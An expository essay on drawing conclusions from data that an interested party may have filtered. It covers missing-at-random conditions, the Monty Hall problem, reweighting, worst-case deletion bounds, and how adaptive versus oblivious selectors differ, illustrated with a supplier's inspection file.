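Campbell and Franklin's rule is that a suspicion of trickery counts against a sample if it is more than negligible. They apply this to a case of Indurkhya's, in which a sealed room holds a million balls, each black or white. Someone inside passes a ball through a slot, the observer returns it, and they repeat this 3,000 times. The ball is black 95% of the time. Indurkhya says that no rational person would conclude that about 95% of the balls in the room are black, since the person inside may be using only one black and one white ball. Campbell and Franklin agree, but attribute this to the suspicious set-up. The example is consistent with their rule, but the rule offers little support to anyone who receives data from an interested party.

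*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* contains a calculation that makes the threshold more precise. It imagines a demon who may have secretly arranged for the learner to receive an unrepresentative sample. Let k be the probability she gives to this. If the demon has interfered, the sample does not match, so

probability that the sample matches = (1 − k) × probability that it matches if nobody interfered.

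If a reader thinks there is a probability k that someone tampered with the sample, and a tampered sample would give her no confidence, then her overall confidence can't exceed 1 − k. Any suspicion above 1% therefore rules out 99% confidence. If she would be 99% confident in an untampered sample, a 5% suspicion lowers her confidence to about 94%, and a 50% suspicion lowers it to 49.5%.

A larger sample does not resolve doubt about how the sample was chosen. Stove's version of the argument concerns samples of 250,000, at least 99% of which are within one percentage point of the population. Hoeffding's inequality implies that fewer than one in 10^21 such samples differ from it by more than that. Almost all of the remaining doubt is then about the selector, and more records from the same source would not change that doubt.

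Williamson derives a similar constraint from Reichenbach's rule. Someone who doesn't know whether a 21-year-old has tuberculosis seems entitled to use the general figure of 17%. But suppose she would say 97% if she learned that he has the disease and 17% if she learned that he doesn't. The laws of probability then allow her to say 17% now only if she is certain that he doesn't have it. Williamson concludes that standard Bayesian reasoning cannot incorporate the rule. For the same reason, a buyer who admits some chance that the supplier edited a file cannot keep the full confidence appropriate to an honest one.

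The essay on Stove uses the demon as a challenge to scepticism's opponents, because no observation bears on whether such a demon exists. A learner who gives equal probability to any two alternatives she cannot decide between would have to set k at 50%. A supplier is easier to judge, because the buyer can ask whether it had access to the file and what it stood to gain, and can look at its past conduct. If an audit found that one in 20 comparable suppliers had removed enough faults to distort the rate, 5% would be a reasonable starting value for k. The file's contents may then change that value, since a dishonest supplier would want her to see a low fault rate.

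### Missing at random

Statisticians usually start from the process that removed the data. In 1976 Donald Rubin stated when an analyst can ignore that process. His main condition is that the data are *missing at random*, meaning that the probability of the pattern of gaps that occurred depends only on the values the analyst can still see.

Suppose the factory made 500 of the 1,000 parts by day, with 25 faults, and 500 by night, with 75. A clerk loses 300 of the night results, regardless of whether the parts were faulty, which leaves 200 night results with about 30 faults. The file now holds 700 results with 55 faults, a rate of 7.9%. A log still shows which shift made each part. Because faulty and sound night parts were equally likely to lose their results, the buyer can apply the surviving night rate of 15% to all 500 night parts. Averaging this with the day rate of 5% gives her the correct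 overall rate of 10%.

She did not need to know why or how often the clerk lost results. But she did need the shift column, and the plain frequency in the surviving file was still wrong. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, warn that people may take the technical term "ignorable" to mean they can forget that data are missing.

The mathematical reason is short. Let θ stand for the unknown fault rates and φ for the unknown rates of loss. To find the probability of what the buyer sees, one multiplies the probability of a complete set of results, which depends on θ, by the probability that the clerk would lose exactly these results, which depends on φ. One then adds up this product over all the values the lost results might have had. If the probability of the loss is the same for all these values, it is a common factor and comes out of the sum:

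probability of what she sees = (a factor that depends on φ) × (a factor that depends on θ).

When she compares two candidate fault rates, the first factor is the same for both and cancels. If the supplier removes records because they show faults, the probability of losing those records depends on the missing values, so it has to stay inside the sum and no longer cancels.

A second condition is that θ and φ are separate, meaning that knowing one would not narrow down the other. This condition fails if a clerk loses results regardless of their content but loses more of them at factories with worse processes. The number of missing results would then be evidence about the fault rate, and a buyer who ignored the missing results would lose that evidence.

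Seaman and colleagues found that statisticians use "missing at random" for two different conditions. Rubin's definition requires independence only for the pattern of missing values that actually occurred. Many later authors require it for every pattern that could have occurred, a condition that *On missing label patterns in semi-supervised learning* (2019) calls "missing always at random".

A selector can exploit the difference. Suppose the supplier passes on all 1,000 records if they show 85 faults or fewer, and otherwise removes some faults. The buyer receives a file with 80 faults and knows that it is complete. Because nothing is missing, Rubin's condition holds, and she can compare candidate fault rates exactly as if the supplier had no policy. But the policy matters if she wants a procedure that would usually come close to the truth over many repetitions, because every complete file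 she receives from a process with a 10% fault rate will show 8.5% or less. Seaman and colleagues show that the stronger condition, together with separate parameters, is enough for long-run claims about likelihood-based methods. For long-run claims about other methods, their theorem assumes that the observed gaps had nothing to do with any of the data, visible or not.

### The Monty Hall problem

A selector can also hide part of a record by sending the learner a message that leaves several possibilities open. Statisticians call this *coarsening*. Missing data are the special case in which each message reveals either the whole record or nothing.

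The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers to let her switch to door 2. Giving each remaining door a probability of one half ignores how the host chose which door to open.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, explain why this fails. The contestant has learned that the host opened door 3, not only that the car isn't there. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, because he will not open her door or reveal the car. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 in that case. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q). If he chooses with a coin toss, q is one half and this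 probability is one third, so she doubles her chances by switching.

Simply ruling out door 3 gives the right answer only if the host was equally likely to open it wherever else the car might be. This condition, called *coarsening at random*, requires the probability of the message to be the same under every possibility that the message leaves open. It holds for door 3 only if q is 1 and for door 2 only if q is 0, so no habit of the host's can satisfy it for both doors.

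If a different host doesn't know where the car is and tosses a coin to choose between doors 2 and 3, he may also reveal a goat behind door 3. He had an even chance of opening that door whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so the condition holds and the car is equally likely to be behind either one. The contestant sees a goat behind door 3 in both games, but the correct probability differs because the hosts follow different rules.

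*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a die and reports either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", tossing a coin to choose when both reports would be true. After the report "1, 2, 3 or 4", the probability that the roll was a 3 is one sixth rather than the apparent one quarter, because half of all 3s lead to the other report. No way of choosing between these reports satisfies coarsening at random.

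Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is sure to hold only when the possible messages never overlap, as when an inspector reports each part as either "hot" or "cool". It can also hold with overlapping messages if the inspector picks the question at random, such as by tossing a coin to decide whether to report a part's temperature or its shift. The messages "hot" and "night" overlap, but the choice of what to report doesn't depend on the part. The condition fails if a selector looks at the part and then picks the more flattering message.

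The learner usually cannot tell from the messages alone whether coarsening at random holds. Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins showed that any pattern of message frequencies is compatible with it when the number of possible messages is finite. For example, someone who recorded only that the host opened doors 2 and 3 equally often could keep the assumption by supposing that the car is always behind door 1. The contestant can reject that explanation because she knows how the show places the car.

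Grünwald and Halpern also describe a drug trial in which some patients drop out before the final blood pressure reading. The condition then means that the drug's effects have the same distribution among patients who dropped out as among those who stayed. In one actual study, physicians judged that the effects were very different in the two groups. The readings from the patients who stayed could not have confirmed or refuted this judgment.

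### Reweighting when the selection is known

If the learner knows how likely each record was to be kept, she can correct even for a selector who targets faults. She weights each kept record by one divided by its probability of being kept, so that it also represents similar records that were not kept.

The oblivious supplier discards each fault record with probability one half, so the buyer gives each fault a weight of 2 and each sound record a weight of 1. If the buyer receives 900 sound records and 50 faults, the weighted file contains 900 sound records and 100 faults, and the estimated fault rate is 10%. The same method works for the careless clerk, who kept 40% of the night results. Each kept result gets a weight of 2.5, so the 200 of them count as 500.

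The estimate is unstable when the probability of keeping a record is small. If the supplier keeps each of the 100 fault records with a probability of 1%, each one kept has a weight of 100. Keeping one fault record gives the correct estimate of 10%, while keeping two gives 18%. There is a 37% chance that none is kept, in which case the estimate is zero.

If a type of record has zero probability of being kept, weighting cannot correct for its absence, because there are no such records to weight. For example, if a supplier removes every record of a fault, the buyer sees the same kind of file whether the process fails 1% or 50% of the time.

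Another source may fill the gap. Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, combine several samples, each with its own known bias. Every kind of record must have a positive chance of appearing in at least one sample, and overlaps must link the samples. Suppose one file covers only cool and warm parts, with twice as many cool as warm, and another covers only warm and hot parts, in equal numbers. The warm parts link the files, so the process must make cool, warm and hot parts in the proportions 2:1:1. If one file covered only cool parts and the other only hot parts, the buyer could not tell how common either kind was.

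Laforgue and Clémençon show that, under these and some technical conditions, empirical risk minimisation on the reweighted data improves with sample size at a rate of the same order as on unbiased data. They need to know only the relative chances of different records entering each sample, because the data determine the overall scale. But they state that no learning method can offer statistical guarantees without some understanding of how the bias arose.

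The buyer's file shows why. Suppose she knows that the supplier kept every sound record, but she knows neither the size of the complete sample nor the chance that a fault record survived. Her 900 sound records and 50 faults then fit any of these assumptions:

| Assumed chance of keeping a fault record | Weight of each fault record | Estimated fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 2 | 10.0% |
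| 25% | 4 | 18.2% |
| 10% | 10 | 35.7% |

Nothing in the file favours one row over another. To narrow the range, she needs information from outside the file, such as a limit on how many records the supplier could have removed.

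## How far a limited number of deletions can shift a frequency

If the buyer knows how many records are missing, she can bound how far their removal shifted a frequency. The bound depends only on record counts, so it holds whether a clerk lost the records by accident or the supplier read the whole file before deciding what to withhold.

### The range for one frequency

Suppose a fraction p of the n records in the complete sample show a fault, and the selector removes ηn records, which leaves (1 − η)n. If every removed record showed a fault, (p − η)n faults remain. If none did, all pn remain. The fault frequency in the kept sample therefore lies between

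(p − η)/(1 − η) and p/(1 − η).

The lower limit is 0 if η is larger than p, and the upper limit is 1 if η is larger than 1 − p. The selector can reach any value between these limits, up to rounding, by removing both faulty and sound records.

With a fault rate of 10% and a budget of 5%, the apparent rate can range from 5.3% to 10.5%. The supplier produced the lowest rate by withholding 50 faults. A rival bidder who withheld 50 sound records instead would raise the apparent rate by only half a percentage point. A deletion budget of η can multiply a frequency by at most 1/(1 − η), about 1.05 here, but it can reduce any frequency of η or less to zero. For example, a selector with a 5% budget can raise the apparent rate of a 1% event only to about 1.05%, but can delete every instance of it.

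The definition of subtractive contamination in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* implies the same cap for an oblivious selector. If a record survives with an overall probability of 1 − η, each outcome is at most 1/(1 − η) times as probable among the survivors as in the true distribution. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove the converse, that a selector can produce any distribution that respects the cap. They write the cap as 1 + ε, so a 5% deletion budget corresponds to an ε of 5.3%.

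### Every question at once

When p is at least η, the frequency can fall by at most η(1 − p)/(1 − η). This limit is largest when p equals η, where it is η. When p is smaller than η, the frequency can fall by at most p. A rise in the share of faults is an equal fall in the share of sound records, so a rise can't exceed η either. Because this holds for every frequency, the total variation distance between the empirical distributions of the complete and kept samples is at most η.

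The distance is exactly η if the deleted records have no values in common with the kept ones. This is always the case when each record includes a unique serial number. If 50 of 1,000 records are withheld, the event "the serial number is one of the 50 withheld" has a frequency of 5% in the complete sample and 0 in the kept one.

The gap between the kept sample and the truth is at most the gap between the kept and complete samples plus the gap between the complete sample and the truth. If the complete sample is within ε of the truth for every question in a class, then the kept sample is within

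ε + η

for every question in the class. The second term involves no chance, because the count holds for every possible choice of deletions. The failure probability therefore stays at 5%, even against a selector that reads the sample first (though it may gain in other ways by coordinating its deletions).

For 1,000 inspections and a 5% deletion budget, the buyer's tolerance for one question grows from 4.3 to 9.3 percentage points. The same 9.3 points cover all cut-offs for casing thickness at once. For a thousand unrelated questions, the tolerance is 12.3 points. With a million inspections, the sampling error for one question would shrink to 0.14 points, but the total tolerance would still be 5.14 points because the 5-point allowance for deletions would not shrink.

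Statistical imprecision disappears as a sample grows, but an *identification problem* remains even if the sample is infinite, and only better data can reduce it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces this distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who formalised it in 1949. The supplier's omissions create an identification problem of size up to η.

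### Averages need a limit on spread

A single record has little influence on a frequency because it can count only as 0 or 1. The average of another quantity can depend almost entirely on one record. Suppose 999 parts cost nothing to repair and one causes a fire that costs $1 million. The average cost is $1,000 per part. If the supplier deletes the record of the fire, the average falls to zero. If the fire had cost $1 billion, the same deletion would have lowered the average by $1 million.

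*Introduction to Robust Statistics* notes that an adversary who can only delete records needs the sample to already contain an extreme one. An adversary who can add records can supply an outlier of any size, so deletion is usually easier for the learner to handle. She still has no guarantee if she assumes nothing about the distribution of costs.

A limit on the spread of the values limits how far a given number of deletions can shift the average. Let μ be the average in the complete sample and σ the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from μ. Let D be the average of the deleted records minus μ.

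1. The complete average is a weighted average of the deleted and kept averages, with weights η and 1 − η. The kept average must therefore fall below μ by ηD/(1 − η). If the deleted 5% cost $95 more than average, the kept average is $5 too low.
2. The squared standard deviation is at least what it would be if all deleted records equalled their own average and all kept records equalled theirs. So σ² ≥ ηD² + (1 − η)(ηD/(1 − η))², and the right-hand side simplifies to ηD²/(1 − η).
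3. It follows that D is at most σ√((1 − η)/η). Putting this into the first step shows that the average shifts by at most σ√(η/(1 − η)).

*A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) uses the identity in the first step to derive a slightly looser bound. A 1% budget allows a shift of up to 0.10 standard deviations, a 5% budget 0.23, and a 20% budget 0.5. The colleague who picks three of a job candidate's 50 papers has a 94% budget, so the average quality of those three can be almost four standard deviations above the candidate's true average.

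For a small budget η, the shift grows with √η, much faster than with η. *Lecture 15* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, gives an example that shows why no better general bound exists. In it, a quantity equals 1/√η with probability η and 0 otherwise, so its average is √η and its variance is 1 − η. A selector that removes every non-zero record brings the average to 0, and this shift of √η is exactly the maximum the formula allows.

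The bound improves if the learner can rule out such distributions, which concentrate as much of their average as possible in a few large values. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) call a set of points resilient if the average of every sufficiently large subset stays close to a common centre. They show that a distribution is resilient around its average exactly when its tails are thin, meaning that the most extreme fraction η in any direction doesn't lie too far out on average. For a normal distribution, deleting the top 5% moves the average by 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 under the general bound, and deleting the top 1% moves it by 0.027, compared with 0.10.

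The σ in these bounds describes the complete sample, which the buyer does not see. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* proves that the variance after deletion is at most σ²/(1 − η), so the kept sample can't look much more spread out than the complete one, though it can look much less spread out. After the supplier deletes the fire, every record in the file shows a cost of zero, and a buyer who estimated σ from that file would conclude that deletions could not matter. She needs a limit from another source, such as a contract that caps each repair at $500. Deleting 5% of the records can then move the average by at most 5% of $500, or $25.

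Some percentiles can be bounded without assuming a limit on the data's spread. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of what economists can learn from incomplete data, gives formulas for these bounds. With 5% of the buyer's repairs missing, the median of her complete sample must lie between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the kept sample, however expensive the missing repairs were. The 99th percentile has no upper bound, because the missing repairs could be the most expensive of all.

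### What the file says about the complete sample

So far the calculation has started from the complete sample, but the buyer has only the kept records. She knows the inspector examined 1,000 parts, and she has 950 records, 50 of which show a fault. The 50 missing records could contain any number of faults from 0 to 50. The complete sample therefore had between 50 and 100 faults, a rate of 5% to 10%.

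In general, if the kept frequency is q and a fraction η is missing, the complete frequency lies between

(1 − η)q and (1 − η)q + η.

The width of this interval is always η. The true count of 100 faults is at the upper end because the supplier removed only faults. Allowing 4.3 points of sampling error on each side, the buyer can conclude that the process fails between 0.7% and 14.3% of the time.

Economists call this kind of interval a worst-case bound. The econometrician Charles Manski introduced it in 1989 with a study of homeless people as his example. Researchers interview a random sample and return six months later to find out how many have a home, but can't locate everyone. Manski's derivation uses the law of total probability:

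P(home) = P(home | found) × P(found) + P(home | not found) × P(not found).

The survey shows what share of the sample the interviewers found and what share of those people had homes, but the share with homes among the people not found could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the interviewers found 80% of the sample and half of those people had homes, the overall share would be between 40% and 60%.

Manski credits the idea of assuming the worst about missing answers to the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, who suggested a conservative analysis of this kind for surveys in 1954. Cochran later played the suggestion down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide interval accurately shows how little the data establish, and that a narrower one requires assumptions someone must defend.

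No analysis of the same file can shorten the interval, because every value in it corresponds to some possible content of the missing records. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* states the same limit for whole distributions. If two distributions are within η of each other in total variation distance, a selector with budget η can make them produce identical data. Suppose one process fails 10% of the time and another fails 15% of the time. If a selector removes 5% of all records in each case, taking only sound records from the first and only faults from the second, both files show faults 10.5% of the time. The buyer couldn't tell the processes apart with any number of records, and any single estimate of the failure rate would be wrong by at least 2.5 percentage points for one of them.

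Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, found that the deletion formula also describes what a learner can infer when somebody has added false records. Suppose that up to 5% of the records are false, that errors occur independently of a record's true content, and that 10% of all records show a fault. The true fault rate is the rate among the records that would remain if the false ones were removed. Because the learner doesn't know which records are false, the true rate could be anything from 5.3% to 10.5%. This is the same range that a selector could produce by deleting up to 5% of the records from an accurate file with a 10% fault rate.

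### Shortening the interval

If the buyer assumes that the missing records resemble the kept ones, the interval shrinks to a single value of 5.3%, which is badly wrong here. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." If she assumes only that the missing records were at least as likely to show faults as the kept ones, her range becomes 5.3% to 10%. This weaker assumption excludes little, but it is easy to defend when the seller chose which records to keep.

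Data from a second source can narrow the bounds further. Manski gives an example with three clinicians whose patients are assumed to have the same chance of survival. The first clinician's data place that chance between 0.4 and 0.7, the second's between 0.2 and 0.6, and the third's between 0.5 and 1. All three bounds must hold, so the chance lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The second and third intervals alone give this result, so the first adds nothing even though it is the shortest.

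For the buyer, the rival bidder could be such a source. She knows from the supplier's file that the complete sample had between 50 and 100 faults. If the rival has withheld 50 sound records from the same sample, his file contains 100 faults among 950 records, from which she can infer that the total was between 100 and 150. Only 100 fits both ranges. Although both files are dishonest, together they give her the exact count because the supplier withheld faulty records and the rival withheld sound ones. A second supplier with the same interests as the first would have added nothing.

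Rates within a subgroup are harder to protect. The supplier took all 50 deletions from the 150 hot parts, so the buyer sees 100 hot parts with 40 faults. As far as the buyer knows, the 50 missing parts could all have been hot, and either all sound or all faulty, so the fault rate among hot parts in the complete sample was between 27% and 60%. This interval is 33 points wide with a deletion budget of only 5%, because the 50 deleted records are a third of the group. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general formula for records that are missing entirely, when the learner does not even know which group they belonged to.

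### When the number missing is unknown

Manski's interviewers know how many people they failed to find, but a buyer who receives 950 records, 50 of them for faulty parts, may not know whether the inspector examined 1,000 parts or 10,000. If M records are missing, the fault rate in the complete sample lies between 50/(950 + M) and (50 + M)/(950 + M).

| Records missing | Lowest possible fault rate | Highest possible fault rate |
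|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 200 | 4.3% | 21.7% |
| 950 | 2.6% | 52.6% |
| 9,050 | 0.5% | 91.0% |

As M grows, the upper limit on the fault rate approaches 100%. A buyer who can't limit M therefore has no upper bound below 100%, which is the bound she needs because she is worried about faults. If she were confident that the supplier withheld only faults, the lower limit would stay at 5.3%, but the upper limit would not improve.

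An upper bound on M is enough. Each interval in the table contains the ones above it, so if she knows that at most 200 records are missing, the rate is between 4.3% and 21.7%. Horowitz and Manski make the same point about erroneous data. Without a known limit on the share of errors, the observed distribution places no restriction on the true one. They argue that robust statistics always assumes such a limit, often implicitly, because a method that tolerates 10% errors is useful only to someone who believes there are fewer than that.

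### What it costs to imitate another process

A selector with no limit on deletions can make the file look like a sample from a different process. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 records, 100 of them faults, and wants the buyer to see a fault rate of about 1%. It keeps all 900 sound records and 9 of the faults. The file then has a fault rate of 0.99% (9 of 909), and the supplier has removed only 91 records.

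The size of the file limits what a selector can imitate. Let p(x) be the true probability of an outcome x, and let r(x) be its probability under the distribution the selector wants to imitate. The complete sample contains about n × p(x) records of outcome x. A kept sample of m records with the right frequencies needs m × r(x) of them. Therefore m × r(x) can't exceed n × p(x) for any outcome, and the largest possible file has about

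m = n × the smallest value of p(x)/r(x)

records, where the minimum covers every outcome that the imitated distribution can produce. In the example, the ratio is 0.9/0.99 = 0.909 for sound parts and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for faults. The smaller ratio gives 909 records.

The size depends heavily on the direction of the change.

| Fault rate the selector wants to show | Largest file from 1,000 records with 100 faults |
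|---|---|
| 0% | 900 |
| 1% | 909 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 500 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 90% | 111 |

If 10% of the records show a fault, hiding every fault and doubling the apparent fault rate both change the frequency by ten percentage points. Hiding the faults requires the selector to delete 10% of the records, while doubling the rate requires deleting 50%. This is because making something rare look common requires deleting most of the common records, whereas hiding it requires deleting only the rare ones.

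Matching the frequencies exactly might look suspicious, because real samples fluctuate. The selector can avoid this with the selective censoring that Vallinayagam and colleagues describe, keeping each record with a probability proportional to r(x)/p(x), scaled so that the largest probability is 1. Here the supplier would keep every sound record and each fault with probability 1/11, which leaves 909 records on average. No statistical test of their contents could distinguish them from an honest inspection of that many parts at a factory with a 1% fault rate. Lechner and colleagues use a similar procedure to turn an oblivious selector into an adaptive one. After the random deletions, they randomly remove more records or restore some so that the total number of deletions matches a fixed budget.

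The more detailed the records are, the more of them a selector must delete to imitate another distribution. Suppose each record reports ten independent kinds of fault, each with a true rate of 10%, and the selector wants them to look like independent faults with a rate of 1%. Shifting one rate keeps about 90.9% of the records. Shifting all ten keeps 0.909 to the tenth power, or about 39%, so 1,000 records yield only about 390. Making all ten rates look like 20% would leave about one record. A selector who expects the buyer to check only one column can ignore the other nine and delete far fewer records.

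Deletions cannot produce some distributions, however large the file. If the imitated distribution includes an outcome that the true process never produces, the smallest ratio is 0. The same happens if part weights follow a normal distribution and the selector wants to show the same bell curve with a higher average. Very heavy parts are more common under the imitated curve than under the true one, by a factor that grows without limit as the weight increases. The selector can only approximate the imitated curve by leaving out its extreme tail.

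If the buyer knows that the inspector examined 1,000 parts, she can work out from the file of 909 that 91 records are missing and that the complete sample had between 9 and 100 faults. If she doesn't know how many were examined, nothing in the file gives her reason to doubt the 1% rate, though whether the supplier gains by this depends on what she expects suppliers to do. The supplier can also hand over exactly 1,000 records with 10 faults if it inspects enough parts to find 990 sound ones. That takes about 1,100 inspections if the process fails 10% of the time, 1,980 if it fails half the time and 9,900 if it fails 90% of the time. The buyer may know roughly how many parts the factory could have inspected. If the factory has made only 2,000, at least 990 were sound and at most 1,010 were faulty.

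## What a selector gains by seeing the sample first

A supplier who reads the finished inspection file before choosing which records to delete knows more than one who must fix its deletion rule in advance. The limit on how far deletions can shift a frequency is the same for both, because it depends only on how many records are missing. But a buyer can use the file for more than computing frequencies, and for some of those uses it matters a great deal whether the supplier read the file first.

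An oblivious selector decides whether to keep each record by looking at that record alone, while an adaptive one can also consider all the others. A rule can be adaptive even if the supplier writes it before seeing the data. "Delete faults until 50 are left" is an example, because the supplier needs the whole file to carry it out.

Blanc and colleagues describe the difference between oblivious and adaptive selectors as a change in the order of two phrases. A method withstands oblivious selectors if, for every distribution they could produce, it succeeds with high probability on a sample from that distribution. It withstands adaptive selectors if, with high probability over the complete sample, it succeeds whatever they delete.

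### Why an adaptive selector is at least as strong

An adaptive selector can imitate an oblivious one by ignoring what it has read and choosing at random in the same way, unless this would exceed its deletion budget. If an oblivious supplier discards each fault record with probability one half, it deletes 50 of 1,000 records on average, but often a few more. An adaptive supplier with a strict limit of 50 has to stop there, which leaves on average about three more fault records in the file than the oblivious supplier would.

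This difference matters less as the sample grows. Blanc and Valiant prove that, for any type of tampering with m records, the imitation differs from the original in at most 5√m records on average. Vallinayagam and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the oblivious selector a slightly smaller budget. For example, a supplier that deletes an average of 40 records out of 1,000 deletes more than 50 only about 5% of the time.

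### Frequencies and choices between rules

Reading the file first gains the supplier almost nothing when the buyer is estimating a single frequency. Blanc and colleagues' argument starts with an adaptive supplier, who can edit each possible complete sample differently. Suppose this supplier edits a randomly drawn complete sample, and one surviving record is then picked at random. An oblivious supplier with the same budget could have produced the distribution of that record. The probability that the record shows a fault equals the fault rate the buyer sees, averaged over all samples. So an adaptive supplier can't push that average below the 5.3% that an oblivious one can reach.

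The adaptive supplier might still do better in an unusual sample, but the lowest rate it can show is seldom far from its average, because replacing one record in the complete sample changes that rate by at most 1/950. With 1,000 inspections and a 5% failure probability, the apparent rate can fall 4.1 percentage points below 5.3% if the supplier is adaptive and 4.0 if it is oblivious.

If the buyer has many questions, an adaptive supplier can look for the one that chance has distorted most and use its deletions on that one. With a thousand questions and 1,000 records, this search gains the supplier about three points, which is the difference between the tolerance for a thousand questions and the tolerance for one. With a million records, it gains about a tenth of a point. The deletions themselves account for five points whether or not the supplier sees the sample first. This is why an adaptive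 supplier has little to gain under uniform convergence, which covers every question in a class at once.

The buyer is choosing between two rules: "hot parts are faulty", which makes 70 errors on the complete sample, and "no part is faulty", which makes 100. Each record of a hot, faulty part is an error only for the second rule, so deleting 31 of them makes the worse rule look better. In other samples, the gap between the rules typically differs from 30 by about 12. An adaptive supplier, which sees the sample first, can reverse the ranking in about 95% of samples with a limit of 50 deletions. An oblivious supplier, which discards hot, faulty records at a fixed rate, needs 47 deletions on average for the same success rate. Seeing the sample first lets the supplier stop at 31 deletions in the typical case, which leaves fewer gaps for the buyer to notice, but to succeed reliably it must still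 be allowed about as many deletions as the oblivious supplier makes.

Blanc and colleagues extend the result to all *statistical query* methods, which use only averages over the file, each accurate to within a set tolerance. Later queries may depend on earlier answers. If the learner rounds each answer to a multiple of the tolerance, then with high probability all the answers fit a single distribution that an oblivious selector could have produced. The sample size needed is of the same order as with no selector, except that deletions multiply it by 1/(1 − η)², or about 1.11 when the budget is 5%. In 2022, every method Blanc and colleagues knew of with proven resistance to adversarial noise could be put in this form.

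### Questions about the file as a whole

Some methods depend on a property of the whole file that no average over records captures. Blanc and colleagues give the example of a method that counts the ones in a series of coin tosses and accepts if the count is a multiple of 100. Similarly, suppose the buyer accepts a shipment if the number of faults in the inspection file is a multiple of ten. An oblivious supplier with a 5% budget can shift the typical number of faults, but the last digit remains random, so the buyer accepts about 10% of the time. An adaptive supplier can count the faults first and delete the excess, such as seven out of 97, so the buyer accepts every time.

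Blanc and Valiant give a more natural example. Suppose each record names the mould that cast the part, out of a catalogue of a million moulds. The factory uses either 10,000 of these moulds or all of them, each equally often, and the buyer wants to know which. In 1,000 honest records, she should find about 50 pairs of parts from the same mould if the factory uses 10,000 moulds, and probably one pair or none if it uses the whole million. She can therefore tell the two cases apart by counting repeats, even though she has seen only a small fraction of the moulds.

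An oblivious supplier cannot hide the repeats, even if it may delete half of all records. It judges each record alone, so it can't tell whether a record's mould has already appeared. If it drops some moulds, repeats among the rest become more common. An adaptive supplier can hide the repeats because it sees the whole sample first. In 2,000 records from a factory with 10,000 moulds, about 190 parts come from a mould that has already appeared. The supplier deletes those and enough others to leave 1,000 records, each from a different mould. The buyer doesn't know in advance which moulds the factory uses, so she can't tell this file from one for a factory that uses the whole catalogue.

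Suppose a learner wants to estimate, to within a constant factor, how many of N possible values are in use. Ignoring logarithmic factors, on the order of √N records are enough against an oblivious selector, but the learner needs on the order of N against an adaptive one. Blanc and Valiant prove this for a selector that may delete half the records and note that the same conclusion holds for any other fixed fraction.

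### Training on a random part of the file

A learner can remove much of the adaptive selector's advantage by collecting more records than her method needs and using only a random subset of those she receives.

1. The inspector draws m records, where m is much larger than the number n that the method uses.
2. The selector reads all m and deletes up to its budget.
3. The learner picks n of the surviving records at random and runs her method on those alone.

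The selector knows the file but not which records the learner will pick from it at random. In the multiple-of-ten example, the supplier leaves exactly 90 faults. A random half of that file contains about 45 faults, give or take four or five, so the chance that the number is a multiple of ten is back to about 10%.

Blanc and colleagues proposed this defence in 2022 and proved that it works when an adversary adds records. They also showed that if any method can neutralise an adversary's adaptivity, random subsampling can do it too, with roughly the square of the number of records. They left deletion open. Blanc and Valiant settled it in 2024 with a theorem that covers every type of tampering at once. Let r be the number of things the adversary can do to a single record, and let γ be a small probability. If

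m is of the order of n⁴ (ln r)² / γ⁴,

then the method on the random part, facing an adaptive adversary, behaves like the original method on n records, facing an oblivious one. "Behaves like" means that for any yes-or-no test of the method's output, the highest probability of "yes" that the adversary can bring about differs by at most γ between the two cases. The same holds for the lowest probability.

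The formula depends on how many options the adversary has for each record, and not directly on the number of possible records. A selector can only keep or delete a record, so r is 2 however much data a record holds. An adversary that can replace a record with any other has as many options as there are possible records. The required sample then grows with the square of the logarithm of that number, which is roughly the square of the number of bits in a record. When the adversary can add records, some dependence on the number of possible records is unavoidable. Blanc and colleagues found a method for which subsampling fails unless m is at least of the order of n times the logarithm of the number of possible records, divided by (ln n)². On an infinite domain, the gap between oblivious and adaptive additions can be unlimited. Lechner and colleagues constructed a class of distributions that a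 learner can estimate from finitely many records against oblivious additions, but not against adaptive ones.

Taken literally, the theorem requires about 500 billion records to defend a method that uses 100 records with a γ of 0.1, ignoring an unspecified constant. A large increase is sometimes necessary. In the mould example, the requirement rises from about √N records to about N. Subsampling works there only because the complete sample is too large for the supplier to delete every repeat. With 10,000 moulds, any file of more than 10,000 records must contain a repeat.

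Subsampling also does not reduce the oblivious part of the damage. If the fault rate in the supplier's file is 5.3%, the rate in a random half of it will also be about 5.3%.

Blanc and Valiant's proof has to handle cases where an adaptive selector does something no single oblivious selector could imitate. Suppose the records are tosses of a fair coin and the selector may delete half of them. It deletes whichever side came up less often, so the file is all heads or all tails, with equal probability. Any two records the learner picks will match, but which side they show is not certain in advance. Independent draws from one distribution cannot have both properties. But choosing at random between two oblivious selectors, one that deletes all tails and one that deletes all heads, gives the same result. Blanc and Valiant prove that, after subsampling, every adaptive selector is close to a random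 choice among oblivious ones. A method that withstands each of those oblivious selectors also withstands a random choice among them.

Fixing the values of a modest number of randomly chosen records gives the mixture. In the coin example, one record is enough because it shows whether the file is all heads or all tails. After that, seeing one of the remaining records gives the learner no new information about the others. In general, fixing enough records leaves small groups of the others nearly independent.

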